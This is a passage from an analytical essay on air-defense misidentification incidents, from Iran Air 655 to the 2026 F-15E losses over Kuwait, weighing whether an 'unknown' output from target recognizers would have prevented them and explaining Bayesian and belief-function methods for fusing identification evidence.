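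The supervisor had called the aircraft a "possible" F-14, but the ship's report to the task force commander about a minute later omitted the word "possible." The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the officer who suggested it was a commercial flight, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

The crew also told the captain that the aircraft was descending toward them, when the tapes show it climbing throughout. The investigators put this down to stress and to a petty officer who unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. (There may have been a further confusion. The airliner's first track number, 4474, passed to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator called up that number for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Another crew member later remembered the airliner at 445 knots, although it was doing about 380. The investigators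 ruled out a mix-up in the data link, which leaves open a mix-up by a person.)

The unanswered warnings were weak evidence against the aircraft, though the captain relied on them. The Vincennes sent some of them on a military frequency, addressed to a fighter. The investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency either, because he was busy with his climb and with two air traffic control centers. They also found that the standard wording didn't make clear which aircraft a ship was calling. Complying with a warning could be dangerous too. On 8 June, a British Airways flight challenged by another American ship turned as directed and nearly hit a second airliner.

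Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would have fired even without the F-14 label. The track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile," he wrote, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes him making the same argument in public. Crowe was defending the crew, so he had a reason to play down their mistake. But the factors he said forced the captain to act don't depend on the F-14 label. They include the gunfight, the takeoff from a military airfield, the closing course, the aircraft's failure to respond and the lack of time.

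Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. This doesn't contradict Crowe, because the two men considered different changes. Crowe imagined removing the F-14 label but keeping the false reports of a descent. Fogarty imagined removing all the errors, in which case the captain would have seen a climbing aircraft sending a civil code inside a civil air route.

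The rules of engagement required positive identification before a crew declared an aircraft hostile and fired on it, unless it showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. The label "unknown assumed enemy" therefore didn't permit the crew to fire, but it did influence how they interpreted everything else. Crowe wrote that the captain had every right to link the aircraft to the gunboats "until proved otherwise." This put the burden of proof on the airliner's pilot, who didn't know anyone was asking for proof. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, ordered his staff to correct the rule about tracks from Iran.

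Crowe also pointed out that the ship's Aegis system was not designed to identify aircraft types. If it had included a recognizer, a rejection would have left the track in the category the standing order had assigned it. A correct match to an Airbus would have given the captain some of the proof he lacked.

The captain of the Sides reached the right conclusion from much the same information. He considered the aircraft's course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and how aircraft in the area had usually behaved. Two of his crew read the civil code and identified the plane as a regular commercial flight. His position was easier, though, because the aircraft was flying past his ship rather than toward it.

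### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force's accident investigation board, under Major General James Andrus, found that the pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them and that the lead pilot had identified them as Mi-24 "Hinds," a Soviet-made type that Iraq flew.

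In this case a person made the identification. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and the pilots had seen few pictures of Black Hawks in that configuration. The lead pilot had to choose quickly, from a fast jet, between the types he had in mind, and he picked the best match, as the simplest software in the previous sections does.

No other check corrected the lead pilot's misidentification. The helicopters were using the wrong code for one IFF mode because nobody had told their crews that the code changed at the Iraqi border. In the encrypted mode, the lead pilot got a brief friendly reply and then nothing. The AWACS crew responsible for controlling aircraft in the zone had tracked the helicopters earlier but didn't warn the fighters. When the lead pilot reported Hinds, a controller only acknowledged the message.

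The wingman made his own pass and couldn't positively identify the helicopters, which amounted to a rejection, but he didn't tell the lead pilot. When asked to confirm, he answered "tally two," meaning that he saw two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as agreement about the type. The rules of engagement required a positive identification, so both pilots would have had a reason to stop if the wingman had said he didn't know. The helicopters were slow and posed no immediate danger to the jets, so the pilots had time for another look.

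This is the best case for an "unknown" output. It depended on rules that protected unidentified aircraft and on waiting having almost no downside.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defense unit fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defenses were expecting retaliation.

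According to the final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, published in March 2021, the unit had moved that night and its crew hadn't realigned the system with north. The resulting error of more than 100 degrees made the airliner appear to come from a direction where no departing flight should have been. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination center, but the message didn't get through. He decided the target was a threat and fired without permission. In the first days after the shootdown, a Revolutionary Guards general had said that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile.

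Iran, whose forces fired the missiles, also ran the inquiry. Canada, many of whose citizens and residents were aboard, complained that the Iranian report didn't explain how so many mistakes had combined. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, and blamed the Iranian authorities for a series of failures. The exact label on the operator's screen has not been established. "Hostile" describes what the operator concluded, and "cruise missile" comes from the general's account.

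Under the procedures the bureau described, an operator who lost contact with the coordination center was not allowed to fire, whatever the target's identity. Labeling the target "unknown" might have slowed the operator down, but he had already ignored a stricter safeguard than that label would have provided.

A recognizer working from the radar echo would have had one advantage over him, because misalignment with north would not have affected its estimate of which side of the aircraft faced the radar. The misalignment shifts the target's bearing and heading by the same angle. A good recognizer could have reported an airliner, and as with Iran Air 655, a correct identification was the output most likely to help.

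### The frigate Hessen and a drone nobody claimed

In late February 2024, the German frigate Hessen was in the Red Sea to protect merchant ships from the Houthi movement in Yemen. It fired two missiles at a large drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper, but both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea.

The public information comes from German defense ministry statements and press reports rather than a published inquiry. According to these sources, the drone gave no IFF reply, and none of the allies the Germans asked claimed it. The ministry said it became clear only afterwards that the drone wasn't hostile. The American drone was apparently flying for a separate counterterrorism mission whose planners hadn't shared its route.

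Here the crew evaluated the aircraft, failed to identify it and fired. As far as anyone has reported, they didn't assign it a wrong type. A second "unknown," from a recognizer, would have given them no new information. It could even have made them more confident, because a crew might count a failure to match any friendly drone as evidence of an enemy one.

The Germans would have identified the drone if their question to allies had reached the right headquarters. They treated the lack of an answer as information about the drone, when it was partly due to whom they had asked.

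### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when, shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived, as Task & Purpose reported.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with reports on other mishaps during the same deployment. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) summarizes the finding that the shootdown was entirely avoidable and that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to it over a long period. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet," but by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use it.

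Other press accounts of the investigation describe a crew who mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. That makes the case similar to the 2003 Tornado case, in which a returning friendly jet appeared on screen as a missile. The accounts are less clear about which identity the track had in the combat system, and about whether software or a person first proposed that it was a missile.

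The remedy depends on whether software or the crew identified the jets as missiles. If software put a missile symbol on the jets, a recognizer that could reject might have withheld it. If the crew inferred a missile from speed and direction, a rejection would have been one more thing to consider in a crowded room, and they might well have fired in self-defense anyway.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

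The most recent and least explained case occurred on the morning of 2 March 2026, when three U.S. F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the American air campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived.

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses." Many people took this to mean ground-based missile batteries. Within two days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the three jets. The two accounts are consistent, since a country's air defenses include its fighters.

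The claim that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three US F-15s has spread more widely than its evidence justifies. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* and many other articles repeat the same newspaper story. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, in Greek, reports that the newspaper relied on three people who knew the investigation's first findings, and that Reuters could not independently verify the story. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated the claim as fact.

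*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) provides some separate support. It mentions specialists who studied images and concluded that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. Valduga also wrote, in late September, that the investigation was still open and that the causes of the misidentification were not fully public. Kuwait had announced its own investigation, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets only as destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait, without naming a shooter or citing any findings.

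Friendly fire by Kuwaiti forces is confirmed. The shooter was likely a Kuwaiti fighter jet, but as of early October 2026 neither government had published an investigation that settled the question.

It is harder still to establish how the Kuwaitis labeled the jets. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, a Romanian article that drew on the Wall Street Journal's story through another outlet, is the only account found that addresses this. By that account, Kuwaiti forces were on the highest alert and declared the F-15s hostile when the jets appeared on radar. If this is accurate, someone may have matched the jets to an Iranian type or flight, or the Kuwaitis may have treated any unexpected aircraft as hostile that morning, much as American ships did with tracks from Iran in 1988.

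A former American fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the incident puzzling. He said a pilot on air defense duty should first send an IFF query, and that even an aircraft that doesn't reply isn't a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. It is not known whether the F-15Es had their IFF on or which rules the Kuwaitis were following, and his description may fit American rules better than Kuwaiti ones.

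Three missiles at three jets also suggest that one identification covered the whole formation. If so, a single mistake cost three aircraft.

### Attackers that nobody engaged

Mistaking a hostile aircraft for a friendly one gets less attention than the reverse. On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Early press reports, citing officials, suggested that the defenders had confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time.

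According to an early military assessment reported soon afterwards, the drone had instead probably flown too low for the base's sensors to detect it. The same reporting described the base as having electronic jamming but no weapon that could shoot down a drone. The confusion with a friendly drone is therefore a hypothesis from the first days rather than an established cause.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the defenders saw the drone and took it for their own, they needed a stricter test for labeling a track friendly. A recognizer's rejection might then have raised enough doubt for someone to sound an alarm. If they never saw the drone, there was no track to label.

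The attack on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, in which an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers, was a failure of detection. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), Army investigators found that radar and other defenses hadn't detected the drone and that no alarm sounded. Better identification rules would therefore have made no difference. The investigators assigned no blame and recommended no discipline, and a survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation.

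Kuwaiti forces shot down the F-15Es the next day, and the timing suggests a connection. A failure to fire also preceded the Vincennes shootdown. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, killing 37 sailors, after the crew saw it coming but didn't treat it as a threat. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they need not wait for the first shot, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on the captain of the Vincennes. Two pairs of events can't establish a pattern, but a recent failure to fire probably has some effect on crews.

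### Would "unknown" have prevented most of them?

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong. "Helped" means that if a recognizer had reported "unknown," the crew would probably have held fire or, at Tower 22, raised an alarm.

| Case | Label at the moment of firing or impact | Would "unknown" have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident wrong label** | | |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | F-14, entered over "unknown assumed enemy" | Probably not |
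| Black Hawks, 1994 | Mi-24 "Hind" | Probably |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Threat, reportedly a cruise missile | Unclear |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missile, according to press accounts | Unclear |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Hostile, by one indirect account; may belong in the next group | Unclear |
| **Unidentified and treated as hostile** | | |
| Hessen, 2024 | None established | No |
| **Unidentified or wrongly cleared, and not engaged** | | |
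| Tower 22, 2024 | Friendly drone, or no track at all | Only if the crew saw it |

Of the six cases in which someone fired, "unknown" would probably have helped in one and probably not in two. The other three are unclear. If "most" means at least four of the six, the claim holds only if "unknown" would have helped in all three unclear cases. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The operator who fired on Flight 752 broke a rule that should have stopped him whatever the label.

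Grouping the cases by label also makes the claim look stronger than it is. Five of the six shootings appear under "confident wrong label," but removing that label might not have prevented all five. Iran Air 655 also had a second label, which Crowe judged was enough for the crew to act. People sometimes shoot because of a wrong label, but they also sometimes apply one to an aircraft they already fear.

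The six targets were an Airbus A300, a Black Hawk, a Boeing 737, a Reaper, an F/A-18 and an F-15E. Any reasonable Western library would include all six types, and an Iranian one would include the two airliners. A recognizer that rejected one of them as novel would have failed on a type it should know. In Kuwait, identifying the type correctly would probably also have shown that the aircraft was friendly, since Iran flies no F-15s. People who cite these incidents as arguments for a reject option are often describing the benefits of a recognizer that gets the type right.

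The rejection would still be valuable when noise, a bad angle or a damaged signal prevents a correct identification, because "unknown" is a better answer than a mistaken "Hind." How much better depends on what the rules then require the crew to do. The Hessen's crew, for example, fired on an unknown.

### The cases that don't become famous

These incidents are known because they went badly. That makes them good for studying how errors happen and poor for estimating how often.

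A list of famous failures can't show whether crews are more often wrong when they fire on unidentified tracks or on tracks they have confidently labeled hostile, because it leaves out the correct shots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over several years crews fire on 10,000 tracks they have confidently labeled hostile and are wrong about 5. They also fire on 20 unidentified tracks and are wrong about 2. The list would contain five wrong labels and only two unknowns, but shots at unknowns would be wrong 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent for the others, which is 200 times as often. The real error rate could be higher for either group and produce the same list.

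The list also omits cases where the same evidence led to the right decision. On 18 April 1988, less than three months before the Airbus was shot down, USS Wainwright fired on an aircraft from Bandar Abbas that ignored repeated warnings and kept closing. The aircraft was an Iranian F-4 fighter, and the missile damaged it. Given what the two captains believed at the time, the encounters looked much alike. A rule strict enough to stop the attack on the airliner might also have stopped the one on the F-4.

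Decisions not to fire are even less well recorded. The judgment of the captain of the Sides appears in an official report only because another ship fired. The US Department of Defense counted 150 challenges by American ships in the Gulf in the month before the shootdown, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to commercial ones. Such counts are rare, and this one covers only aircraft that a ship had decided to challenge. Estimating the benefit of an "unknown" output would also require data on the tracks that nobody challenged, including the label each one carried and what it turned out to be.

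## Combining a rejection with other evidence about the track

The interpretation of a rejection depends heavily on what share of the aircraft in the area are hostile, which a list of famous shootdowns doesn't show. After the same output, a track may be almost certainly friendly in one place and probably hostile in another. The crew also has other evidence, such as the IFF result, the route, the place where the track first appeared and reports from other units.

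### Prior odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 mean one hostile aircraft for every four friendly ones, or a 20 percent probability that a given track is hostile. The odds before the evidence are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is the share of hostile aircraft that produce the evidence divided by the share of friendly aircraft that do. ("Friendly" includes airliners and other neutrals here, until a later example separates them.)

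If a recognizer rejects 60 percent of hostile objects and 5 percent of friendly ones, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 12. A missing IFF reply has a ratio of 10 in the earlier example of 200 aircraft, where all 10 enemies were silent but only 19 of the other 190 were. The table applies both likelihood ratios to two situations. The first has the friendly-to-enemy ratio that the Defense Science Board gave for Iraq in 2003, and the second is a raid.

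| | Mostly friendly sky | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, hostile to friendly | 1 to 4,000 | 1 to 10 |
| After the rejection (× 12) | 12 to 4,000, or 0.3% | 12 to 10, or 55% |
| After the missing IFF reply (× 10) | 120 to 4,000, or 3% | 120 to 10, or 92% |

The evidence is identical in both columns. In the first, a crew that fired would hit a friendly aircraft 97 times out of 100.

A moderate error in the prior has a limited effect on the result. If the true odds in the raid are 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 10, the result is 86 percent, and at 1 to 5 it is 96 percent. Using the raid's prior when there is no raid is more dangerous. A crew that has just received a false warning will calculate 92 percent for a track whose real probability is 3 percent, and it cannot detect the mistake from the track itself. Similarly, the Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752 was expecting an American attack.

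The recognizer's rates are illustrative, and the published tests described earlier don't break rejections down by allegiance. Real rates could be much worse. If a recognizer rejected 25 percent of friendly aircraft, a rate within the range Rainey and colleagues found for familiar vehicles, the likelihood ratio would drop from 12 to 2.4, and the raid result would drop from 92 to 71 percent.

A rejection can be evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Suppose the library lists only enemy types, so the recognizer rejects 5 percent of hostile aircraft and 60 percent of friendly ones. The ratio is 1/12, and a rejected and silent track in the raid has an 8 percent chance of being hostile. Anyone who interprets a rejection therefore has to know whose aircraft are in the library.

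### Route, origin and reports from other units

Other evidence enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose that 40 percent of friendly aircraft and 2 percent of hostile ones match a filed flight plan, so a match multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 1/20. If the rejected, silent track in the raid also matches a flight plan, its odds of being hostile fall from 120:10 to 6:10, a probability of 38 percent.

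Origin needs more care, because the crew can count it twice. This happens if a commander sets higher prior odds for tracks that come from the direction of an enemy airfield and the crew then adds the track's origin as separate evidence.

Reports over a data link can also lead a crew to count the same evidence twice. If a neighboring battery labels the track hostile because its own radar followed the aircraft from an enemy runway, the report is strong new evidence. But if the neighbor based its label on the same missing IFF reply, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the crew's assessment. The receiving crew usually sees only the word "hostile" and can't tell what the label was based on.

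### Clues that share a cause

Multiplying 12 by 10 assumes that the two clues are independent within each group. Among friendly aircraft, for instance, those the recognizer rejects must be no more likely to be silent than the rest.

Small friendly drones break the assumption that the clues are independent. Many carry no IFF, and a new model could easily be missing from the library. If the clues were independent, 0.5 percent of friendly aircraft (5 percent of 10 percent) would be both rejected and silent. Suppose drones raise that figure to 3 percent. All the hostile aircraft in the example are silent, so 60 percent of them are both rejected and silent. The combined ratio is then 60/3, or 20, instead of 120, and the raid result falls from 92 to 67 percent.

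In the extreme case, every friendly aircraft that the recognizer rejects is also silent. The combined ratio is then 12, the same as for the rejection alone, so the missing reply adds nothing. Engineers can avoid guessing by counting how many known friendly tracks were both rejected and silent. This takes more data than measuring each clue separately, because the combination is rarer.

### NATO's identification data combining process

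NATO has standardized a version of this calculation as the "identification data combining process," the name used in the contents list of *STANAG 4162* (2009), an edition since replaced. Two public papers by engineers who worked with the process describe it. Stroscher and Schneider, who had helped develop the standard, wrote *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000). *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, which Bodenmüller based on work at Airbus, gives a fuller account.

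In outline, the process works like this:

1. The system decides which track a sensor report belongs to.
2. It turns the report into a declaration, such as "no IFF reply."
3. It looks up how likely that declaration is for each kind of object the sensor can tell apart. The resulting row of numbers is a likelihood vector.
4. It converts the vector into classes that matter for identity, such as own military, enemy military and non-aligned civil.
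5. It checks the vectors from different sources for conflicts and then multiplies them together.
6. It applies Bayes' rule, using prior probabilities called the force mix ratio.
7. It calculates the expected loss of each possible identity and recommends the one with the lowest.

The fourth step does something that the simple odds calculation can't. IFF, for example, sorts aircraft by whether they have a working transponder with the right key, and a table called the mapping matrix records what share of each identity class has one. If D is the declaration, O₁, O₂ and so on are the kinds of object that the sensor can distinguish, and B is an identity class, the conversion is

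p(D | B) = p(D | O₁) × p(O₁ | B) + p(D | O₂) × p(O₂ | B) + …

Suppose 95 percent of friendly military aircraft have a working transponder, and 2 percent of those still fail to produce a reply because of interference. The chance of silence from a friendly military aircraft is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05, or 6.9 percent. For enemies and airliners it is 100 percent. Here is the full calculation for a rejected, silent track, using invented numbers and only three classes:

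| | Own military | Civil | Enemy military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force mix ratio | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of no IFF reply | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of a rejection | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Probability after both | 3% | 19% | 78% |

Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the track is an airliner, so a second IFF interrogation would help very little. The crew should look for a flight plan or a civil code instead. With only two classes, hostile and friendly, the crew would not have known which check to make.

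The last step uses a loss table with a row for each identity and a column for each class. In Bodenmüller's version, the rows are unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. With the losses used earlier for a mistaken shootdown, a missed attacker and a wait, the expected loss for the track above is about 222 for hostile, 78 for friendly and 5 for unknown, so the system would recommend unknown.

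A rejection enters this process as one of several likelihood vectors, and the process outputs "unknown" only if that identity has the lowest expected loss. The loss table can change with the situation, for example when the alert state rises or the aircraft enters a self-defense zone, so the recommended identity may change even without new sensor reports.

The process can also show units what an identity is based on. According to Bodenmüller, units that exchange only final identities, as they do over Link 16, can't assess the evidence behind them, so it is better to exchange likelihood vectors. A unit could then see, for example, that its neighbor's "hostile" came from a missing IFF reply that the receiving unit already knew about. Stroscher and Schneider add that this takes little capacity, because every unit already stores the vector for each possible sensor output.

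A rejection doesn't fit easily into the one published example of a recognizer in this process. Bodenmüller's camera-based recognizer produces a probability for each platform category, and the system uses those probabilities directly as a likelihood vector. If the recognizer has no reject output, it again has to choose among the listed types. It would be safer to treat "rejected" as a separate declaration with a measured chance for each class, as in the table above. The standard format allows this, since Bodenmüller treats "not received" from ships' identification transponders as a declaration with its own row of probabilities.

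Little public evidence shows how well the process performs. Stroscher and Schneider tested a prototype with simulated and live data in a German air defense control center. They found it feasible and were satisfied that imprecise priors didn't distort the results, but they gave no error rates. They also noted that live data didn't behave as the sensors' specifications suggested. Bodenmüller reports that results met operators' expectations and that the supporting data are restricted. All three engineers described systems they had helped to build.

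The treatment of shared causes is also unclear. Stroscher and Schneider multiply the vectors, assuming that the sources are conditionally independent, and Bodenmüller also multiplies them. The 2009 edition of the standard has a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies," so its drafters knew about the problem, but neither paper explains the options.

### Belief that doesn't have to name a type

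The NATO process requires a list of classes that covers every possibility. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) drops that requirement. Farrell, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, uses a method that the mathematician Philippe Smets published in 1990.

Ordinary probability must be divided among the individual types. In the transferable belief model, a sensor can assign belief to any set of types, as long as the total is 1. Belief assigned to the whole list means that the object is one of the listed types, but the evidence doesn't show which. Belief assigned to the empty set, written ∅, means that the object is none of them.

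Each of the three kinds of rejection then corresponds to a different set. A recognizer that can't distinguish an F-16 from a MiG-29 assigns its belief to the set {F-16, MiG-29}. If the data are too poor to judge, it assigns its belief to the set of all types in the library, and if the object matches none of them, to the empty set. Probability has particular trouble representing poor data. With four types in the library, a recognizer with no information about the object would report 25 percent for each, the same output as if it had found the four equally likely.

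Combining two reports works by intersection. If one sensor supports {F-16, MiG-29} and another supports {MiG-29, Su-24}, the product of their beliefs goes to MiG-29, the only type in both sets. For each set A, the rule is

m(A) = sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs X, Y whose overlap is exactly A

If X and Y have no type in common, the product goes to the empty set. Dempster–Shafer theory, an older method, multiplies the same way but doesn't allow belief on the empty set. It adds up the products from pairs with no type in common, and *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* calls this total the global conflict, κ. The method then discards this total and divides the remaining beliefs by 1 − κ so that they add up to 1.

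An example usually credited to the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows what this division can do. A patient with headaches sees two doctors. The first is 99 percent sure of a migraine and gives 1 percent to a stroke. The second is 99 percent sure of allergies and also gives 1 percent to a stroke. The products are:

| | Second doctor: allergies, 0.99 | Second doctor: stroke, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: migraine, 0.99 | 0.9801, nothing in common | 0.0099, nothing in common |
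| First doctor: stroke, 0.01 | 0.0099, nothing in common | 0.0001, stroke |

The two doctors' diagnoses agree only in the bottom right cell, where stroke has a value of 0.0001. The other three cells add up to 0.9999. Dempster–Shafer theory discards those three and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which gives stroke a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The transferable belief model keeps the original values, with 0.0001 on stroke and 0.9999 on "none of these."

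Farrell considers the second answer closer to common sense. But the false certainty arises because the first doctor gave allergies a probability of zero and the second gave migraine zero. If each had given the other's diagnosis 0.1 percent and reduced the stroke to 0.9 percent, ordinary multiplication would give 48 percent for migraine, 48 percent for allergies and 4 percent for a stroke, which sensibly reflects their disagreement. An engineer can prevent much of the trouble by never letting a recognizer assign exactly zero to a type.

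The certainty also returns when the model turns beliefs into probabilities for a decision. It divides each set's belief equally among the set's members, then divides the result by 1 − m(∅). For the patient, this is again 0.0001 divided by 0.0001, so the probability of a stroke is 100 percent. Farrell's software would therefore have to show the belief on the empty set next to the probabilities, or the crew would never see the warning.

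One part of the method, replacing a list of possible types with a few broader categories, is useful even to someone who doesn't accept the rest. Farrell tried it on a list of 754 types. Real evidence about an object's maximum speed, maximum altitude and friend-or-foe status left 19 types possible. Two categories one level up in the classification covered all 19 without any loss of information. Going up another level left a single category but lost too much information. A system like this can give a crew two broad categories where a simple recognizer would report an ambiguity rejection. The article doesn't report how often such answers were correct.

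### When two tracks cross

Identity evidence can also end up on the wrong aircraft after two radar echoes merge and separate again. Farrell describes two traditional responses. One is to mark both tracks unknown, which throws away everything the crew had learned. The other is to leave both labels where they were, in which case each has a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

His alternative is to combine the two tracks' beliefs with "or" instead of "and," and give the result to both. The products now go to the union of the two sets. Suppose that before crossing, track 1 has 0.9 on attacker and 0.1 on civil aircraft, and track 2 has the reverse. Afterwards, both tracks have

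- 0.09 on attacker,
- 0.09 on civil aircraft, and
- 0.82 on "one or the other."

Each track has a 50 percent chance of being an attacker and a 50 percent chance of being a civil aircraft. Both are in some sense unknown, but the system still stores the fact that neither is, for example, a friendly fighter.

Now a sensor observes track 2 clearly and reports 0.9 for civil aircraft and 0.1 for attacker. Combining this with the shared belief gives 0.819 on civil aircraft, 0.091 on attacker and 0.09 on the empty set. Converted to probabilities, the values for civil aircraft and attacker are 90 percent and 10 percent, the same as before the tracks crossed.

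Farrell also claims that the system can deduce that the other track must be the attacker. But his worked example updates only track 2, and his rules don't apply the new evidence to track 1. Ordinary probability can do this if the system records that the aircraft either swapped places or didn't. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, and the original estimates for the two aircraft were independent, the new report makes it 82 percent likely that track 2 is the original civil aircraft. The chance that track 1 is the attacker then rises from 50 to about 76 percent (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1).

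Late evidence makes this harder. In another of Farrell's examples, an image taken at minute 70 reaches the system at minute 150, after two tracks merged at minute 140. The system keeps a history of when each track was clearly separate. It attaches the image to the right track as of minute 70 and then works forward through the merger, so the image affects the beliefs about both aircraft. Without such a history, a crew might attach the image to whichever track looked right at minute 150.

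### What belief on the empty set doesn't prove

In the crossing example, 9 percent of the belief ended up on "none of these," even though both aircraft were on the list. That 9 percent came from multiplying the beliefs assigned to statements that couldn't both be true.

Evidence on the wrong track can put a much larger figure on the empty set. Suppose a recognizer looks at a MiG-29 and puts 0.8 on MiG-29 and 0.2 on the whole list. A radio receiver picks up signals from a nearby F-16, and the system attaches them to the MiG's track, with 0.8 on F-16 and 0.2 on the whole list. The combination puts 0.16 on each aircraft, 0.04 on the whole list and 0.64 on the empty set. A recognizer looking at a new drone could also put 0.64 on the empty set, so the crew can't tell from the number alone whether they need to find out about a new aircraft or take a piece of evidence off the track.

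The figure also grows with the number of reports. Lefèvre and Elouedi, in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the*, work on this problem, point out that belief on the empty set can never leave it, so after many combinations it approaches 1. Here is what happens when every report gives 0.9 to MiG-29 and 0.1 to F-16:

| Number of reports | Belief on "none of these" | Probability of MiG-29 |
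|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.41 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.65 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.88 | Over 99.9% |

The reports agree completely, and the model becomes practically certain that the object is a MiG-29. Yet it also puts 88 percent of its belief on the empty set, which stands for the object being something else. A rule such as "treat the track as a new type when belief on the empty set exceeds 0.5" would trigger just because the radar had watched the object for a while. Destercke and Burger note that researchers have questioned whether belief on the empty set is a valid measure of conflict.

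Reports from the same radar are rarely independent, so multiplying their masses isn't justified. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* suggests that when independence is doubtful, the analyst should choose the combination with the least conflict, and the least specific one if several tie. For two identical reports, this pairs the 0.9 with the 0.9 and the 0.1 with the 0.1. The result is the same as a single report, with no mass on the empty set, which is right if the second report only repeats the first.

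The result also depends on where the designer assigns the belief left over from an uncertain report. In one of Farrell's examples, an intercepted signal indicates a military aircraft with confidence c, and he assigns the remaining 1 − c to the empty set. If c is 0.8, the receiver's 20 percent doubt is treated as belief in an object that isn't on the list. Combining two such reports that agree puts 0.36 on the empty set. It seems more natural to assign the remainder to the whole list, since doubt about the signal isn't evidence that the object is new. The same two reports would then put 0.96 on military aircraft and nothing on the empty set.

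A high value on the empty set is still worth showing to a crew, as a sign that something doesn't fit. The software should also record where that belief came from. If it came from one sensor alone, an unfamiliar type is a reasonable first guess. If it appeared only when two sensors' reports were combined, the crew should first check whether both reports belong to this track. The NATO process uses a more limited alarm, which compares the likelihood vectors in pairs and warns the operator when a class is very likely according to one source and very unlikely according to another. The warning shows which sources disagree but doesn't suggest a new type as the explanation. The process also compares the combined evidence with the force mix ratio in a similar way, which would alert a crew in the mostly friendly sky that the prior was outweighing strong evidence.

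### An explicit "other" class

Someone who prefers ordinary probability can handle new types by adding an "other" class to the list. The list is then complete, Bayes' rule applies, and there is no need for an empty set. Bodenmüller's example list of air platforms has 12 categories, from fighter to balloon, and the last is "other air target."

It is hard to estimate how likely a given measurement is if the object belongs to "other." Engineers can measure how often an F-16 fits the F-16 entry poorly, because they have F-16s to test. They can't do the same for "other" because they have no sample of all the aircraft they've never measured.

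The choice can determine the answer. Suppose 1 percent of the objects in an area are of unlisted types, and 0.1 percent of listed objects match the library as poorly as the object on the screen.

| Assumed share of unlisted objects that fit this badly | Probability that the object is unlisted |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 83% |

If most of the unlisted objects are very similar to listed ones, the first row may be about right, since few will fit badly. If most are balloons and small drones, the last row may be closer. We can't tell from the measurement which row applies.

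One way to estimate the share is to remove each known type from the library in turn and run the recognizer on it. This at least gives a measured number, but it assumes that future unknowns will resemble the removed types. Flynn and colleagues had trouble with "confuser" vehicles that were not in the training data, which is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

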